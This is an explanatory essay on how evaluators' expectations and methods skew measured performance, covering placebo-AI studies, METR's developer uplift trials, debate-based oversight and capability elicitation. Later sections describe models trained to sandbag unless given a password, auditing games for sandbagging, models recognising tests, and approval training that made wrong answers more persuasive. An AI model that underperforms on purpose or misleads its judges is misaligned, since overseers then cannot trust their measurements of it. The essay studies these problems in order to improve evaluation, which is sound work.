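Some researchers have isolated the effect of expectation by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two such experiments online, asking people to rearrange letters to make words. In the first, they told some participants that the system would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and others that an AI would adjust it by reading their stress through a webcam. The difficulty never actually changed. The two groups solved 71.1% and 67.6% of the puzzles, neither significantly different from the 70.6% solved by people who expected no help.

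In the second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it. On average, they expected to get 24.4 right with the supposed AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 each time (61.2% and 60.8%). Their average prediction was almost exactly right for the AI and too low for working alone. People who expected a bigger advantage from the AI did get a somewhat bigger one (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for an effect on performance, but they did not assign people stronger or weaker expectations, and someone who felt sharper before one half of the session might both expect more and do better in that half.

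Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, gave people one of two descriptions of an AI system that did not exist. They told 31 people that it had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users, and 33 that it had done the opposite. Participants then identified letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second, with the AI supposedly active half the time. Both groups expected to do better with it. When they thought it was on, they responded slightly faster (604 milliseconds compared with 611) and slightly more accurately (90.1% compared with 89.4%).

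The evidence for that small improvement is weaker than it looks. The analysis allowed each person a different average speed, but not a different response to the AI, so it treated about 22,000 key presses as independent evidence of the effect. The average difference in speed was 0.12 times its standard deviation across people. With 58 people, this gives a test statistic of 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, and significance requires roughly 2. Kloft and colleagues also fitted a cognitive model of decision-making, which suggested a larger effect. But the effect was no different in people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI, which would be odd if belief caused the effect.

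Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 more people online. Those who had to pass a comprehension test expected less of the AI than those who didn't and, unlike earlier participants, didn't expect it to help them get more right answers. The negative description may therefore have seemed not to lower expectations earlier partly because participants hadn't read it carefully.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested 28 students with an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students that it had no AI support, that machine learning was smoothing its movements, or that an AI was adjusting it using signals from a sensor under their other hand. To make this convincing, they staged a small connection error. The students clicked on targets, and the researchers measured throughput, which combines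 speed and accuracy. In its basic form, it is:

throughput = log₂(2 × distance / width) / time

A target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second. The students averaged 5.54 bits per second without the supposed AI, and 5.57 and 5.60 with it. Their expectations had risen from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

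| Experiment | People analysed | Expected performance with "AI" | Self-rating afterwards | Measured performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosch, first | 255 | Higher with one of two descriptions | Higher with the same one | No clear difference |
| Kosch, second | 75 | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Kloft, laboratory | 64 (58 for performance) | Higher | Higher | About 1% faster, 0.7 points more accurate |
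| von Felten | 28 | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The last two experiments don't really conflict, because von Felten's students also did up to 1% better with the sham AI, and a study of 28 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2025) did find that people performed better when they believed they were testing a research-based keyboard, so an expectation can sometimes change how well people type. On the whole, though, a false belief in AI help seems to change what people say about their performance much more than the performance itself. These experiments used short sessions and simple tasks, and nobody in them had to go without a tool they relied on every day.

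### Sixteen experienced developers

The best-known uplift trial in programming shows a wide gap between the believed and measured effects of AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for the AI evaluator METR, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each one. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

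| Source of the estimate | Time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecasts | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even the lower end is far from what anyone predicted. The developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, though they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took.

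The "measured" times were also self-reports, because developers logged how long they had worked on each task. They believed AI was speeding them up, so biased memory would probably have shortened the times they logged for AI tasks. Misreporting due to expectation is therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown, and may even have made it look smaller than it was.

Expectation could have caused a real slowdown by changing what the developers did. They were free to ignore the AI, but several said that being in the experiment led them to overuse it. Those who reported experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally, though with 16 people this is weak evidence. The developers may also have concentrated harder on the tasks where they couldn't use AI. In the screen recordings, they were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when AI was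 allowed, which fits either less effort or time spent waiting for the AI.

The developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. If some of that extra code was useful, completion time alone understates how much they got done, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that tasks with AI allowed took longer because the tasks grew.

### When people won't work without AI

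METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and reported in February 2026 that it no longer trusted the design. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably sped developers up by then, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

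Many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer holds back three of those four, AI saves half an hour out of seven, or 7%. The random assignment is still fair, and 7% is correct for the remaining tasks, but it understates how much time AI would save on the developer's usual tasks.

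Dropping a task after learning its assignment is worse, because it makes the two groups of tasks different. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If people mostly abandon the longest of these, the remaining ones are shorter on average, which makes AI look less helpful.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse. METR thinks high expectations of AI were the main reason, but the pay, the tools and most of the developers all changed between the two trials, so their effects can't be separated. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour high speedups, so the figure illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a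 better estimate.

Experts who run other uplift trials face similar difficulties. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, they described problems including fast-changing models, large differences in people's skill with AI and changing ideas of what people can do without it. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. For that person, working without AI meant giving up a habit, so the same trial in 2022 would have measured something different.

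### An order to double output

An employer can state its hopes much more forcefully than a researcher can. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

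| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

(He and colleagues give the review figures as changes over the study, so their starting dates may differ slightly.)

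The number of pull requests doubled, and so did the number each reviewer had to handle. It is much less clear whether the amount of useful work doubled. The typical pull request grew, so the developers didn't just split their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI tools can make code longer, so lines of code are not a very good way to check whether the higher count reflects more useful work.

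A manager's announcement might raise output by itself, as in Dov Eden's experiments on leaders' expectations. If the June 2025 order to use AI had this effect, everyone's output should have jumped soon afterward. He et al. found an increase of only about 10% associated with that date, and it disappeared in a fuller model. Most of the gain came after each developer started using AI and grew as they used it more. This is fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect of the order, although the order probably persuaded many people to start using AI.

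How much of the increase AI caused is uncertain. In He and colleagues' main estimate, adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The total increase was a factor of 2.09, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for company-wide changes, including better models, new habits and pressure from management. Two other methods, which compare new AI users only with people who hadn't yet started, give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and someone who decides to meet the target may adopt AI and change other habits in the same month.

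The reviewers worked for the same company and knew about the same target. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. This could be because reviewers had less time for each pull request, or because blocking one would have counted against the target. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. Slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, wouldn't show up in that figure.

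### Judging answers one can't check

People who oversee AI may have to judge answers they can't check themselves. Researchers imitate this by giving a judge a question about a text that only the judge's advisers, who are people or models, can read. In one version, called debate, two advisers argue for different answers. In another, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. A judge who guesses between two possible answers will be right 50% of the time.

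The results depend a lot on the procedure. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading two rounds of written arguments didn't make people more accurate on hard reading questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let judges question human advisers over several rounds, and the judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

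The judges in these debates knew that one of the two answers was right, an advantage that a real overseer may lack. If two AI systems both defend wrong answers, the judge can only pick the better argument.

Michael and colleagues compared human advisers with less skilled AI ones. They found that more skilled advisers made judges more accurate in debate, where an opponent argues the other side, but less accurate in consultancy, where there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues also found that judges in debates were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

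When no opponent argues against a model's answers, persuasive ones can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval made its answers more convincing but no more correct. After the training, people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The same kind of training can also teach a model to defer to a user's mistaken beliefs, but the experiment did not test that separately from persuasion in general.

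These experiments compared kinds of help for judges but didn't vary their pay or the feedback on their verdicts, so they don't show whether either would make people better overseers. Feedback might help, but Kluger and DeNisi found that it can also make performance worse. A critic that lists an answer's flaws may also suggest to judges that they should find fault. To separate useful criticism from this cue, researchers would need to include plenty of correct answers and count how many the judges wrongly reject.

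An overseer's presence can also affect the people whose work is being judged. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. Then 251 judges saw pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human", although all the writers had used the same chatbot. In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

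Tabach treats the comparisons as independent, which makes a result this far from 50% look very unlikely to be chance. But they involve only 41 pieces of writing, so each piece appears in nearly a hundred comparisons. If some pieces sound more human than others, and this typically shifts their chances of being chosen by 10 percentage points, the margin between the two groups would have a standard error of about 3 points. The warned writers' 4-point lead would then be consistent with chance. The writers had also copied nearly all their text straight from the chatbot, so the warning had little opportunity to affect their writing. Since neither choice was correct, the experiment does not measure how accurate the judges were.

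### How people set the human baseline

A human baseline is people's score on a test, which researchers compare with the score of an AI system or of people using one. The baseline depends on whom the researchers recruit and how hard those people try. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks. AI might have helped newcomers to the same projects.

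*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy on biology questions was about 5% with ordinary internet access and over 17% with AI. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI.

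When the baseline is this low, a little discouragement can change the odds ratio a lot. With the AI group at 17%, the ratio would fall from 3.9 to 2.7 if people without AI had tried as hard as the others and scored 7%. On most of the tests, the gap is too wide for discouragement to matter much. In one coding task, for example, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. On a long-form virology test, the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 compared with 0.53), so they evidently hadn't given up altogether.

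Researchers also affect the baseline when they decide whose results to discard. Kosch and colleagues excluded people who solved two or fewer of 20 puzzles, and Kloft and colleagues left six of their 64 participants out of the performance results for very low accuracy or too many missed responses. Excluding these people is sensible if they weren't trying, but it raises the average, and researchers rarely do the same for AI systems. Pay also affects the baseline, because people on a flat fee may perform well below their best, as they did in the key-pressing experiment.

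### What the researchers said and who said it

The placebo experiments are the only ones here in which researchers deliberately varied what they told participants about the help they were getting, but they didn't vary who said it. Kosch and colleagues' participants read the description on a web page. In von Felten's experiment, a supervisor who knew the condition also read it aloud. A confident tone could have added to the students' expectations, though it evidently had little effect on their clicking.

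Tabach varied whether writers thought a detection tool would check their work, which changed the evaluator's behaviour but not the judges'. The debate experiments varied the adviser. In METR's trials and the novice biology studies, the researchers varied access to AI but did not control for their own influence. The study by He and colleagues assigned no conditions, and every engineer at the company received the same order from the same executive.

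A trial could give everybody the same AI tool and randomly choose whether a representative of its maker or an independent sceptic introduces it. If people do better after hearing from the maker, the tool can't explain the difference. Adding two groups without the tool, one for each speaker, would show whether the speaker also changes the tool's measured benefit.

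## Separating the evaluator's influence from capability

Randomly assigning who introduces an AI tool would show how much the speaker changes people's scores, but not how well those people could have done at their best. Inferring capability from a score requires further assumptions, which differ for successes and failures.

A success shows that a test-taker can do a task if:

- the right answers are too frequent to be guesses, and
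- nobody supplied them.

A failure shows that a test-taker can't do it if:

- the questions were clear and the grader read the answers correctly, and
- the test-taker tried, under conditions that would have drawn out the ability if it existed.

The horse Clever Hans was right far too often to be guessing, but his questioners were supplying the answers. When Claude refused to discuss bombs with a Russian villager, it was able to answer, but the conditions kept it from doing so. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a single success without outside help shows that a capability exists, but to show that it doesn't, an evaluator has to rule out success under every untested condition.

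### When the question contains the answer

An evaluator can supply part of an answer through the wording of a question. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine open-weight models with questions about law, finance and medicine. In one case, the model has to pick the legal category for a person who wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed. The question can suggest the right category ("courts") or a wrong one ("consumer"). When the question suggested no category, the models chose correctly 55% to 62% of the time. The table shows how suggestions affected three of the models.

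| Model | Question suggests the right option | Question suggests a wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

Although Llama 3.1 70B has ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, an evaluator who hinted at the right answers would have rated Mistral about 21 points higher than Llama. An evaluator who hinted at wrong answers would have rated Mistral 33.5 points lower than Llama. Subtracting the same number of points from every score to account for hints wouldn't correct the comparison, because the more suggestible model gains more from them.

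Yes/no questions can't be neutral because they have to name a possible answer, as "Is this a courts question?" does. An evaluator can name the right answer in half the questions and a wrong one in the other half, so a model that always says yes scores 50%.

Kim and colleagues also report that no model got every yes/no version right for even one case. This is a strict standard, because each case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every version right in only about 4% of cases. The models also had to answer in a few words without reasoning first, and none had more than 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may well resist hints better.

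A right answer can also come from a lucky guess or a shortcut. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for the root causes of faults, found that 15% to 23% of each model's correct answers were not grounded in evidence. An evaluator can check for this by asking for the evidence as well as the answer.

### When a model hides what it can do

A single wrong answer is weak evidence of inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and a misread answer as other possible causes, and recommends looking for consistent failure on similar questions.

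A model that consistently fails a test may still have the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models trained to show some of their abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, they imitate a much weaker model. An evaluator who doesn't have the password will see only weak performance, however many questions the test includes. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) write in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that behaviour alone may not distinguish a latent capability from an absent one.

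Researchers who train a model to underperform unless it is given a password can use the password to check their conclusions about its capability. That check isn't available for a model that underperforms because of habits learned in training, or for a bored volunteer paid a flat fee.

### Blinding, scripts and extra evaluators

With human participants, researchers usually start by keeping evaluators from knowing who is in which condition. But participants can reveal their condition by how they behave. Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that people who have just been through something frightening may look anxious. An evaluator who notices this and knows the hypothesis may nudge the results towards it, or overcompensate and distort them. To check the blinding, researchers can ask evaluators afterwards to guess each participant's condition, though correct guesses may only mean that the treatment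 had a visible effect. Blinding also doesn't remove the effects of an evaluator's identity and general manner.

Scripts and computers make sessions more alike, but they don't entirely remove the experimenter's influence. Klein and colleagues note that participants may infer from a program what the person who wrote it expects. Automation can also lower everyone's score. A child may give up sooner in front of a screen than with a friendly examiner, and the automated test would then be fairer for comparing children but would underestimate what each can do.

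As with the two red teams, having every evaluator test people in every condition cancels out differences in how kind or severe the evaluators generally are. According to Rosnow and Rosenthal, using several evaluators also helps because each one tests fewer people, and so has less time to learn how to influence them and less chance to see early results that shape later ones. But if all the evaluators want the same outcome, adding more won't remove the bias.

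### Rosenthal's expectancy-control design

A researcher can measure the bias from expectations by varying the expectation separately from the treatment. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe an experiment by J. R. Burnham in which 23 experimenters each trained one rat in a maze. About half the rats had brain damage from surgery, and the rest had undergone sham surgery that left the brain intact. Burnham told each experimenter that their rat was either brain-damaged or intact, but some of these labels were false.

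| | Labelled "damaged" | Labelled "undamaged" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| Undamaged | 48.2 | 58.3 |

An ordinary experiment would have had only the correctly labelled rats, and would have found a difference of 58.3 − 46.5 = 11.8 points. With all four groups, a researcher can split it:

effect of damage = [(48.2 − 46.5) + (58.3 − 49.0)] / 2 = 5.5

effect of label = [(49.0 − 46.5) + (58.3 − 48.2)] / 2 = 6.3

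So the label accounted for over half of the apparent effect of brain damage. Rosnow and Rosenthal conclude that the expectancy effect was somewhat larger than the effect of the surgery, but with about six rats per group, a difference of 0.8 points between the two effects doesn't establish that. The label also seems to have mattered much more for undamaged rats (10.1 points) than for damaged ones (2.5 points), but that difference could easily be due to chance too.

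The design works only if the experimenters believe the labels. Many teachers in the classroom experiments didn't believe what researchers told them about pupils they already knew. The design also measures the effect of an expectation that researchers planted, which may be stronger or weaker than the one an evaluator would have formed alone. The scores in all four groups may also be too low if, for example, every experimenter handles rats roughly.

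### Treating evaluators as a sample

Researchers usually want a conclusion that would hold for other evaluators, not only for the ones they happened to employ. A statistical model can allow for this by treating the evaluators as a random sample from a larger population. In the pain studies, testing more people couldn't make up for having only two experimenters. Crossing evaluators with conditions doesn't fully solve that problem, because a treatment may work better with some evaluators than with others. If each evaluator tests m people in each of two conditions:

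variance of the measured difference = Vd/E + 2Vp/(E × m)

E is the number of evaluators, Vd is the variance across evaluators in the true difference between conditions, and Vp is the variance among people within a condition. If Vd is 36 and Vp is 225, testing 80 people gives a standard error of 4.5 points with 4 evaluators and 3.6 with 20.

With only four evaluators, the estimate of Vd will be very rough. Real evaluators are also seldom a random sample. They are more often students from one laboratory who share a supervisor and a way of running sessions, so the model can't show what would happen with evaluators from elsewhere.

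### What changes when the test-taker is a model

A researcher can save a conversation with a language model and continue it from the same point twice, once with a professor asking the question and once with a pupil. Everything before that point is identical, and the researcher can repeat either version at will. A psychologist can't return a human volunteer to the moment before a question. The method works best with open-weight models, because a company may update a commercial model between runs or, as happened to Anand, return stored replies.

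When a program sends the prompts and checks the answers, the researcher's voice and posture no longer matter. The researcher's expectations can still affect the result by changing how much effort they put into the prompts. They may rewrite a failing prompt ten times if they expect the model to succeed, but stop after the first if they expect it to fail. Setting the same number of attempts for every model in advance prevents this.

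In other ways, the evaluator's influence is harder to isolate with models than with people. There is no neutral asker, because a model given a prompt that doesn't mention one still responds as if to some kind of user. Such a prompt also looks most like a benchmark, so the model may recognise it as a test. An elaborate introduction is unrealistic too, since few real users begin by stating their job and education. An experimenter can hide a study's purpose from a volunteer with a cover story, but everything the model receives about the asker is in the text, where it can look contrived.

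### Four askers and four paraphrases

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same questions from four different askers, and then in four neutral paraphrases that don't mention an asker.

| | Scores (%) | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four askers | 78, 77, 74, 79 | 77 | 4.67 |
| Four paraphrases | 78, 75, 77, 78 | 77 | 2.0 |

The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. For the askers, that is (1 + 0 + 9 + 4)/3, and for the paraphrases (1 + 4 + 0 + 1)/3. The model scored five points lower for one asker than for another, but some of that gap may come from wording, because paraphrases alone produced a three-point gap and each asker's description also changes the wording of the prompt.

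The ratio of the variances is 4.67/2.0, or about 2.3. Each variance has only three degrees of freedom (four scores minus one), so the ratio would have to exceed 9.3 to be significant at the 5% level. If askers made no more difference than paraphrases, and the scores followed a bell curve, a ratio of 2.3 or more would turn up about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.15 to 36. The experiment therefore can't establish a social effect or rule out a large one.

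With 20 askers and 20 paraphrases, a ratio of 2.3 would just reach significance. A smaller next step is to write several new descriptions of the asker who got 74% and test them on new questions. If that asker's score stays near 74% while the others stay near 78%, the phrasing of one description is unlikely to explain the gap. Repeating a single prompt would show how much of the variance among paraphrases is noise.

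In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a paraphrase in a similar way to study models' internal activity. They measured how closely parts of a model work together. Telling models to underperform reduced this measure by at least 0.31 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points. That supports their conclusion, but the margin is small and another paraphrase might have closed it.

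### Estimating the ceiling

The highest score, 79% in the example, is usually an overestimate of capability, even though the evaluator's influence can lower scores, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If four paraphrases are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, then by luck, the highest will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

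Counting a question as solved if any of the four askers got the right answer is much worse, because four independent guesses on a four-option question include a right one 68% of the time.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to draw out more of a model's capability. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which its developer has not trained to refuse, and to give it scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organises its work. Using this version would avoid refusals like the one about bombs. The other is to train the model further on the task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffolding and the amount of computation. A score from prompting is only a lower limit on capability, because a better prompt may exist.

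Further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably restore performance. Training on a single correct demonstration fully restored every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. Even when the second team could use training, it classified only two of the five models correctly. Training therefore gave good estimates of what these models could do, but it didn't reliably show which ones had been trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for other reasons may be harder to restore.

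Training also raises the question of whether the model had the ability beforehand or has just learned it. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model takes in. A right answer "costs" −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a guess among four options costs 2 bits. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is:

EDL = total cost of the training answers − (number of answers × final cost per new answer)

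The loss on each training answer is measured in bits just before the model trains on it. Suppose two models start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.1 bits after one example, so its total loss is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits and its EDL is 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.05 bits per answer, so its total loss is 105 bits and its EDL is 95 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first almost certainly had most of the ability already.

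Experiments support the idea. *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully trained one. So few parameters can't store much new knowledge. But there is no obvious cutoff between eliciting an ability and teaching one, and a model that needed 20 bits in the example would be hard to classify. Some early gains may come from learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from acquiring a capability.

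Researchers can try to recover suppressed performance by changing a model's activations instead of retraining it. Niyigaba and colleagues recovered some this way in all four models they tested, though the amount varied, and the model's accuracy when answering honestly fell by at most 1.25 points. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports a method that matched the results of further training on most of the models tested but failed on others. In both studies, the researchers had caused the underperformance and knew what the models could do without it. When a model's full capability is unknown, a score that rises from 40% to 60% shows only that the capability is at least 60%.

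Probes are less useful for this purpose, because a model may not be able to use everything a probe can read from its activations. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, probes for deception looked promising but raised false alarms about ordinary models.

With all these methods, the more an evaluator does to make sure that a failure is real, the greater the risk of supplying the answer. A hint in a prompt, a demonstration too close to the test or a tool that finds the published solution can each hide a real inability. The best protection is to test with new questions that the evaluator hasn't used for prompting or training.

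### What to disclose

Readers can't judge how much the evaluator influenced a result if the paper leaves out how the test was run. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A result from one model with reasoning switched off is weak evidence of what AI can't do, though the audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong.

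Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers models and their settings. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, also ask how the researchers chose the evaluators and what instructions they gave them. Klein and colleagues' list for psychology experiments goes further, and includes what the experimenters knew and what they could have expected to find. They also complain that the passive voice in methods sections hides who did what. Combining these lists with the problems above gives something like this:

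| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model and date | Exact version, tested on 3 March |
| Settings | High reasoning, no web search, limit of 20,000 tokens per answer |
| Who wrote and ran the test | Two of the developer's employees, who expected a gain of 5 points |
| What the prompt states about the asker | Nothing in the main test; four askers, in five phrasings each, in a second |
| Choice of prompt | The team tried 12 on practice questions and kept the best |
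| Feedback during the test | "Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong |
| Graders | Three people who didn't know which model they were grading |
| Variation in scores | Separate figures for askers, paraphrases and identical repeats |
| Other elicitation | Helpful-only version tested; no further training |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | It mentioned one in 4% of its written reasoning |

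Most of these items can be reported in one sentence each. The full wording of the prompts takes more space but can go in an appendix. Publishing the questions is riskier, because later models may train on them and then score well from memory. Evaluators can publish everything except the questions, along with a few sample questions, and let outside researchers inspect the remaining questions privately.
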